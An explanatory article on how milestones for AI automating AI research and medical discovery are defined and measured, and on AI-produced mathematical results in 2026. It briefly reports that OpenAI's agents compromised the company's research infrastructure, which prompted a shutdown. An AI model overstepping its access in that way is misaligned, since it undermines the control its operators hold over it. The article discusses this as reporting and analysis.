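# AI That Builds Better AI or Cures Diseases on Its Own: What the Milestones Mean and How They Are Measured

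## Background: how AI models and other inventions are made

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development that people used to do. It can be partial, as when a model writes the code for an experiment that a person planned, or full, with no person needed at any step. The best-known milestone named by companies and forecasters is an AI that designs and trains its own successor. A related milestone in medicine is an AI that finds a cure for a disease without human input.

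For the first milestone, suppose a company gives an AI model a computing cluster and one instruction, to produce a better model. The model picks ideas, tests them on small models, writes the training code, runs the training for several weeks and checks the result. If the new model beats the old one and can do the same job, the process can repeat. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, calls this recursive self-improvement, the usual name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says there that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

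In an example of the second milestone, someone names a disease, and an AI proposes a molecule, has robots test it, and plans the trials, and patients get better. A small part of this happened years ago, when Eve, a robotic laboratory system that screened existing drugs for use against neglected diseases, identified a compound first developed against cancer as a candidate for treating malaria. A candidate still has to be tested in people before it can become a treatment. That takes much longer than testing a new AI model, which a computer can do in hours or days.

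### Where the ambitions come from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of AI that builds better AI its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in a collection on organism.earth), and he expected that once such machines existed, they would design all later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. Since people designed that machine, it should be able to design something better than itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep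 it under control". Retellings often drop this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it.

Good thought someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that it would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry has held up fairly well. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists two earlier examples of such thinking: a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long, and Good's own 1959 description of the intelligence explosion.

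Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that machines would keep getting better, not how long each would take to design the next or whether the improvements would grow or shrink. Forecasters call the period in which AI rises from about human level to far above it "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would last months, years or decades. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus even on whether progress would speed up or level off as AI does more of the research. The participants' views rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement.

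The second ambition was set out more recently in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021), which called for AI systems that can do research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, split this into two goals. One is an "AI Scientist" that works with a high degree of autonomy and produces discoveries at scale. The other is a system that also chooses its research topics strategically and can explain why a discovery matters and how the system made it. He wrote that the prize is a symbol and that a single lucky find would not be enough, since the aim is a continuous flow of discoveries. His rather playful test is that the challenge is met, for practical purposes, when the Nobel committee has to worry about whether a candidate is a person.

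According to a paper from the Cabinet Office of Japan, "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would have been too vague a target, and a good data-analysis program might have qualified if the wording had left out "autonomously". Ross King, one of the challenge's organizers, told Scientific American that an AI might reach the standard before 2050.

Kitano was encouraged by board games, where programs that search enormous numbers of positions overtook the best human players. He also listed three ways science is harder than Go: the space of possible hypotheses has no clear boundary, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate while board positions are exact, and checking a hypothesis usually means doing an experiment, which takes time and money. He thought all three were manageable. The third matters most for any claim about cures.

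### Six phases of AI development

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using a huge body of examples, until the model's output improves. Computers make the adjustments, but people have traditionally done nearly all the other work of building a model. Measuring how much of that work AI has taken over requires a list of the tasks.

Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States task by task. It doesn't help much with AI research. The closest entry starts with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers more or less the whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore proposed a task list for this one occupation in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list sorts more than sixty tasks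 into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports the group's earlier interviews with eight researchers and engineers, gives a good picture of what people do in each phase.

A team might want to make a language model cheaper to run by changing its attention mechanism, the part that lets the model focus on the most relevant parts of a text. The first step is deciding whether this is worth doing ahead of other projects that need the same people and computers. This step also includes deciding later whether to continue if the results start to disappoint. The next step is design, in which the team plans which variants to try, what size of model to use, what to compare them against, and what result would count as success.

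Building means writing the code and preparing the data. Owen's interviewees distinguished a first rough version, which only has to work, from later work to make an established system faster or use less memory. Both involve debugging, and one interviewee expected a fairly complex method to need about five rounds of it.

In the run phase, the team starts the training and keeps it running. Epoch AI divides this work into monitoring runs and fixing problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. People running small experiments barely notice this work, but those who worked on large models described it as a serious challenge. One of them kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs.

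To analyze a result, researchers work out what caused it, such as whether the new attention mechanism produced the improvement or something else changed as well. They read the model's outputs and compare their results with other people's work. They also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Finally, the team communicates its findings, feedback, status reports and decisions. Most of this is informal talk within a project, and several of Owen's interviewees treated the published paper as something of an afterthought.

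The phases don't always happen in order. A bug in the build phase can require a small investigation, with a hypothesis about the cause, an experiment to test it and a result to interpret, all before the original experiment has started. A phase's importance also doesn't always match the time it takes. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that choosing and planning are extremely important to a project, yet these seem to take little dedicated time. Most of the time goes to engineering and debugging. An AI doing the work that now takes half of a researcher's time might therefore be doing much more or much less than half of what makes the research succeed.

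For each task, Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates it, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. A deeper worry is that the list describes how people work now, while AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. They might have no need to write each other summary memos, for example.

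OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company reports reaching its "automated research intern" milestone, uses the six phases to classify how its researchers use agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. For example, an agent can run the code it writes, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot that only suggests code leaves a person to run it.

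### Compute and algorithms

Besides labour, the other big input is compute, which means either the chips, software and data centres that AI needs or the number of arithmetic operations they carry out. Epoch AI uses "training compute" for the compute used in a model's final training run, which produces the version a company releases. Experiment compute is used in all the trial runs before that, where companies find out which ideas work and catch problems while they are still cheap to fix.

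AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with a projected $9 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that most of the 2024 money went to research and experiments. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs were a small share of such spending at all three. A company at the frontier needs many experiments because it has many plausible directions to choose from and nobody ahead of it to copy. Most of the cost of having an AI train its own successor would therefore come from finding out what to train.

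Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for building AI models, which lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to more efficient use of it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

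Forecasters like effective compute because it makes a smooth line on a graph, but it measures an input. As Epoch AI points out in its taxonomy proposal, nobody has a principled way to estimate how much of it AI would need to match the best human researchers, so any date forecast by extending the line depends on a guess at that amount.

### Why speeding up one step is not enough

Suppose AI makes one part of a project much faster and leaves the rest alone. Let the whole project take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that goes to the part AI speeds up. If that part now goes s times as fast, it takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by

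1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work goes eight times as fast, then p = 0.5 and s = 8, and the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the old time, a speedup of about 1.8. Raising s to 100 increases the speedup only to 1.98, and no value of s can raise it above 2, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. Raising p helps far more. If 90% of the work goes eight times as fast, the speedup is about 4.7, and the limit is 10 however large s gets.

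Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the part that stays slow is the bottleneck. In the first case, the half that AI did not speed up takes eight ninths of the time that remains. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort, and it names compute as another limit. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the company's code.

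The formula assumes that the parts of a project can be separated cleanly and that the amount of work in each stays the same, and neither is quite true of research. A team that can write experiment code in minutes will probably run more experiments and may learn things that careful planning would have missed, in which case the formula understates the gain. It can also overstate the gain, because unreliable AI output needs checking, which adds to the slow part of the work. One of Owen's interviewees argued that in work nobody has done before, writing the code yourself is how you come to understand the experiment well enough to fix it later. If that is right, handing the coding to AI makes the analysis harder.

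The potential speedup is smaller in medicine. If a hypothetical treatment took two years to discover and eight to test in people, an AI that found the molecule instantly would cut development from ten years to eight, a speedup of 1.25 times. To do much better, AI would have to shorten the testing as well. Anthropic thinks more capable systems might help run more productive trials, but that no amount of intelligence would let them learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

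## How the milestones are defined

An AI that fixes a bug in a training script and an AI that plans a year of experiments are both doing AI research, in a sense. To tell which milestone a system has reached, a definition needs to answer four questions:

1. Which work does the AI have to do?
2. How much do people still direct it?
3. What is the standard of comparison? It could be an average researcher, the best team in the world, or the pace of progress before AI helped.
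4. What evidence would show success?

The table shows how the best-known milestones are defined. Three come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last row covers statements about disease by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic.

| Milestone | Work | Human direction | Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
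| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks | People choose the tasks and direct the work | A skilled researcher, who would need a few days for some of the tasks | No stated success rate |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Larger research projects | People supervise | An AI researcher of no stated level | No stated test |
| Recursive self-improvement (Anthropic) | Everything needed to design and develop a successor | None in the design and development | None | A successor that the AI built by itself |
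| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | All the coding at the leading AI company | People do the rest of the research | The company's own engineers, working without AI | An estimate of which the company would rather give up |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | All the research at an AI company | None needed | The best human team in the world, working without AI | An estimate of which the company would rather have |
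| Cures for most diseases (Hassabis, Amodei) | Biology and medicine | Not specified | For Amodei, the progress biologists would make without AI | Fewer people falling ill and dying |

The last column has the least detail. None of these definitions includes a passing score, such as a required success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI (2025) announced both its targets in a livestream on 28 October. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company planned to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could use a large amount of compute to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". By March 2028 it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger projects autonomously. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the first an "intern-level AI research assistant" and the second a "legitimate AI researcher". He warned that the company had missed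 goals badly before.

Altman thought this was a better kind of goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI of broadly human ability that he said had become overloaded. He said it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by a given date "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. The livestream offered only a partial definition. Pachocki came closest when he measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. He put the models available then at about five hours, judging by contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. The next day The Information called the intern target a "very specific prediction", though it was specific mainly about the month.

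In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described current systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. Without a definition of the end point, that estimate can only be an impression. OpenAI also expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Discoveries are a different measure of progress, since a system could complete many research tasks without discovering anything.

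The next spring, Pachocki gave a more concrete definition of an intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), describing it as a system that can take on tasks that would take a person a few days. A few weeks later, in the podcast interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (Unsupervised Learning, 2026), he said the two targets differ in how long the system works mostly by itself, or how specific a task people have to give it. He thought OpenAI was close to a system that could carry out a researcher's particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect one in 2026 that would respond usefully to "go solve alignment", meaning the whole problem of getting AI to act as people intend. He also said that anyone building something larger still has to supervise, and needs an overall vision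 to see which pieces fit together.

When OpenAI declared the first target met on 6 September 2026, it used a new definition. An intern was now a system that people direct and that "can carry out well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under the 2025 wording, the intern was supposed to speed researchers up, but the later definition covers only what the system can do. A system could meet it without saving any time, for example if checking the result of a three-day task also took three days. OpenAI does say that many of its staff think agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but that is not part of the definition.

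The word "can" also leaves the required success rate undefined. It applies both to an agent that finishes one such task in ten and to one that finishes nine in ten. OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, but gives no figure for tasks of several days.

The wording of the 2028 target has also changed, from a "fully automated" researcher in the livestream to one that "can work under human supervision". The new target may be just as ambitious, because supervision can mean anything from reading the results once a month to assigning every task. The change is consistent with the stated aims of the chief scientist, Pachocki, who wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main difficulty is automating AI research in a way that keeps people part of the process.

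Still, the target is vague enough that reporters have interpreted it differently. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described a system that could set its own research questions. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* described a researcher that OpenAI would release to the public. OpenAI promised neither of these in its September post.

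### Building a successor or replacing the staff

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This covers every phase of development, from choosing what to test through analyzing the results, but the definition doesn't compare the system with human researchers. A slow and wasteful system that built its successor alone would therefore qualify, while one that made every researcher ten times as productive but still needed those researchers would not.

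Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, uses a similar standard for "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning an AI that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Both definitions describe an ability, so a company could have such a system and never let it try, in which case the evidence would have to be indirect. A single success would not be complete proof either, because the successor must also be able to build its own successor. Anthropic's one-sentence definition doesn't state this requirement, though the company does imagine Claude continuously improving future versions of Claude.

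Anthropic distinguishes full recursive self-improvement from a future in which AI does most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. Its milestone therefore depends more on who chooses the direction than on how much of the work AI does. Even in the fully automated case, Anthropic expects people to move into oversight and verification, so "fully autonomously" does not mean that no people are involved.

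The AI Futures Project instead asks what a company would be willing to give up. AI 2027's earlier *Timelines Forecast* used a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The speed refers to how long a task takes from start to finish, so the AI need not write or think 30 times as fast. The job didn't include choosing what to work on. Two of the forecasters expected the first such system to have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition didn't require it.

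The next version was the Automated Coder, briefly described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) as full automation of coding. Under the fuller definition in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an AI is an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

This milestone is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of useful code a month without AI, the AI could produce 120 without the engineers, and together they produce 500. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the AI meets the milestone. But firing the engineers would cut output from 500 to 120, so a sensible company would keep them. An AI could therefore reach the milestone without any engineers losing their jobs, and well before "full automation of coding" in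 the ordinary sense.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone extends the same idea to all of research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The bar is much higher, partly because the work includes choosing and interpreting experiments and partly because the comparison is now with the world's best researchers.

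Definitions of this kind avoid long arguments about which tasks count, but it is nearly impossible to observe whether a system meets them, because no company will ever face the choice. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said they didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which a company can at least try to measure.

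### Curing most diseases

The medical goal has no definition as detailed as these. Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might one day help cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He expected this to bring prevention or treatment for most of the diseases people now suffer from.

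Hassabis spoke of AI helping with cures, and Amodei imagined an AI doing the job of a lead scientist, which might control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Neither was predicting cures without people. Amodei's AI could decide what to do while people do the lab work, whereas OpenAI's intern carries out what people decide.

His standard of comparison is also hard to apply. Nobody will ever see how far biologists would have got in a century without AI, so even after a decade of spectacular progress, people could still dispute whether the prediction came true. "Cure" can also mean finding a promising molecule, showing that it works in patients, or getting it to everyone who needs it. A count of AI-designed molecules would be a poor measure of the last of these.

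OpenAI has also used cautious wording about curing disease. In the 2025 livestream, it said its foundation would commit $25 billion, and that one of the two initial aims was to help cure disease. Pachocki told Unsupervised Learning that a model meant to cure cancer would at some point have to learn about the real world, perhaps by running an experiment and learning from the result. Someone would first have to connect the model to a laboratory where it could run experiments.

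### What "without human input" could mean

People can contribute to a research project by setting its goal, supplying its compute, correcting its mistakes or approving its result. A claim that an AI worked alone may be true for only some of these contributions.

Goals differ in how much they leave open. Anthropic illustrates this with the tasks it gives staff as they gain experience. A new engineer might be told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might have to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI could do the first two jobs without help and still depend on people for the third. Some human goal will probably always remain, since even the instruction to build a better model is one. It makes more sense to ask how much of the thinking people have already done when they give the instruction.

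People also supply the compute, and they can take it away. When OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. If people decide every day which experiments to run, they are doing part of the research, which is a different contribution from paying for the data centre.

Correcting mistakes is the human contribution that a summary is most likely to leave out. A person who points out in one line that an agent is testing the wrong thing may have saved the whole project, but that line would add little to a count of the minutes people spent.

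The useful test of an AI system's autonomy is how the quality of the work changes when people step back. Requiring human approval doesn't settle this, because a company may keep the requirement after the research no longer needs it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Removing a manager's approval of training runs would make the research worse if the manager regularly rejects bad ideas, but not if the approval is only a safety check.

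Whether AI has met a milestone depends heavily on the definition, as an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

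This looks like the work of a very good research intern by OpenAI's definition, because people set the agents a well-defined task that had occupied skilled researchers for more than a few days. It falls well short of recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition. The agents were not building a successor, they didn't choose the problem, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One project can't show whether the Automated Coder milestone has been met, because that depends on whether a company would rather lose its human coders or its AI coders.

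Pachocki offered two alternative ways to distinguish an intern from a researcher, by the length of autonomous work or by the vagueness of the task. These can give different answers, as they do here. The agents worked for a long time with little direction, which points towards a researcher, although the 800 hours are a total for agents working in parallel. The task came with a fixed score, which points towards an intern.

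### OpenAI as its own examiner

The obvious objection to OpenAI's September announcement is that the company assessed its own work. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, made the measurements and announced the result. Gear Live thinks the figures are probably accurate, but nobody outside the company can check them. Kahn likewise reported that OpenAI had met the target by its own metrics.

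Much of the published evidence also concerns how heavily researchers use agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that a count of agent working days measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The objection is fair, though OpenAI did not make up the standard at the last minute. Pachocki had publicly mentioned tasks of a few days about six months before the company declared success. The bigger problem is that the standard sets no required success rate and no limit on human help. Independent measurement would help only if the standard set both. Without them, even an outside examiner with full access to OpenAI's records would struggle to fail the system, unless its agents had never completed a task of that length.

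Gear Live's alternative is to watch whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. That is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has built a research intern. A company with more chips could speed up without one, and a good intern could make little visible difference if something else is holding the research back. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

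OpenAI says it publishes the measurements because AGI should be under democratic control, which requires an informed public. It argues that reports on risks and incidents are not enough for this, because people also need to know how AI is changing research inside the companies that build it. It also wants disclosure to become normal and says companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. OpenAI's November 2025 recommendations had already called for AI companies and governments to keep measuring and reporting AI's effects. After the September post, OpenAI published its second set of measurements in November 2026.

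These are good reasons to publish, and the public knows more because OpenAI did so, but that doesn't make the definition any stricter. OpenAI says it wants to help the field move towards shared standards of measurement, which would answer much of the objection if people outside OpenAI helped write them. It also says it will balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information, so outsiders may get a shared standard before they get the records needed to apply it.

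## Discoveries that a computer can check

If OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, anyone can run a checker on it instead of trusting the company. The checker accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier steps and a few standard axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first.

Automatic checking makes even an unreliable AI useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in ten thousand tries, a computer can reject the other 9,999 overnight, which no mathematician would read. Similarly, a test program can run new code, compare its answers with known ones and time it. Chip designers can simulate a rearranged circuit and compare its outputs with the original's long before anyone manufactures it. Easy checking is probably the main reason AI made discoveries in these fields first,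 though it also helps that the work needs no laboratory.

According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 discussion, the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thought that AI could help with the long tail of mathematical problems, especially where answers can be checked reliably, but that frontier research still depended on human judgement. Less than a year later, the claim about human judgement already looks doubtful for mathematics.

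### How AlphaEvolve searches for a better program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, depends entirely on cheap checking. It looks for better computer programs by a process modelled on evolution, in which a language model supplies the mutations. Suppose the goal is to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. The search goes like this:

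1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores every attempt. Here it would check that the answers are right and count the multiplications.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
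4. The best correct programs go back into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve preserves a variety of programs, not just the top scorer. Otherwise, every later program would descend from a single one that scored well early on. AlphaEvolve can evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. The language model itself doesn't change during this process, so the loop is not recursive self-improvement.

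Step 1 can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring rules led to valid solutions. If the evaluator in the example tolerated small rounding errors, the search might settle on a program that uses very few multiplications but gives slightly wrong answers. Someone would have to notice this and tighten the test.

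### Matrix multiplication and Google's own computers

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. That remained the general record until AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates that, applied repeatedly to large N×N matrices, the new method needs about N^2.792 operations, compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's.

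The theoretical record for very large matrices is much lower, and Google DeepMind and its academic partners improved it in August 2026. Mathematicians write the best possible exponent as ω. To prove that ω is below some number, they solve an optimization problem in which any solution that satisfies the constraints proves a bound, so attempts are again easy to score. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

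The researchers also reported how much of this improvement came from AlphaEvolve. They first reformulated the problem and designed a new optimizer that could handle about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the previous record. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved their optimizer, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. About 60% of the reduction therefore came before AlphaEvolve was used.

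Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels, the low-level routines that multiply matrices on a chip. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also said that AlphaEvolve had made one kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, so AI was already slightly speeding up the training of AI. The overall gain was much smaller than 23% because speeding up one part of a process only shortens the time spent on that part, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

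### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

AlphaEvolve needs a score that can rise gradually, and most open problems don't have one. By 2026, general-purpose models could attempt such problems directly. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. One of its models had found the disproof when the company tested it on a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Much bigger results followed in the autumn.

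In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which holds that a wave can focus very strongly only briefly. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*).

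The question therefore came from a person, and presumably so did the decision to try it, since *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI evaluates its models on open research problems during development. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the results. For local smoothing, the experts advised OpenAI to publish the AI's own proof straight away, so others could start rewriting it only after it was public.

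**3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. They assumed something similar about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in an n-point network, which takes about n³ steps. They used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard.

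In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. This refuted both assumptions, which ruled out any reduction in the exponent. The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would by itself save less than 2% of the steps.

An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography, and asked it to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens (very roughly 12 million words) "with no human input". Both 3SUM and shortest paths can be converted into finding a few chosen entries of a matrix product. The algorithm takes a 1982 method for computing the whole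 product and skips the operations needed only for the other entries. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches, starting from different formulas, without success.

Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one part of the argument with known results, and worked out further consequences. Anthropic then used a model to check the main results in Lean. Within the month, other papers, including *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026), simplified the argument again.

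**Invariant subspaces.** A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. Rotating a globe moves almost everything but leaves the axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians asked whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, must have such a subspace. On 14 November, an internal Claude model proved that some do not by building an operator without one.

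Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces where the idea came from. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a weaker version of the problem. OpenAI's operator was made of blocks whose separation always leaves an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of one block with small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The paper is five pages long.

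The history of this problem shows why a mechanical check is useful. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap turned up within days. In 2023 Per Enflo posted another proof of the same answer, which other mathematicians never validated. Lean settles such disputes much faster, but a person has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the statement in the paper. Anthropic itself lists some differences, including an extra factor of two in one estimate. Outsiders can also compare the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces.

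### What people still contributed

The 3SUM session comes closest to discovery without human input, because nobody corrected the model or gave it hints. Even a little help can make it unclear how much a model did on its own, as in an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a long-standing bound on a related question. It treated this finding as doubtful at first, and reached the result only after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts". The prompts may have contained no mathematics, but without them the model might have stopped too early.

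"No human input" also describes a single session, not the whole research programme. When a computer can check proofs easily, a company can run a thousand sessions and publish the one that worked. The proof is no less correct, but to judge how often the model succeeds alone, readers also need to know how many sessions failed.

People also mostly decided what to work on. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is an extreme case. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that staff heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and on 1 September they set a new model to work on the rest. The effort used about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, publicly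 questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. If it had, a good part of the idea would also have come from people.

The 3SUM case is harder to classify because Claude did something other than improve the constructions it was given. It may have chosen a better goal for itself. But the task included verifying constructions that assume a certain problem is hard, and showing that the problem is easier than assumed could count as thorough verification. Either way, the hypotheses it refuted and the questions behind the other two proofs were already well known, so none of these cases shows an AI inventing an important new question.

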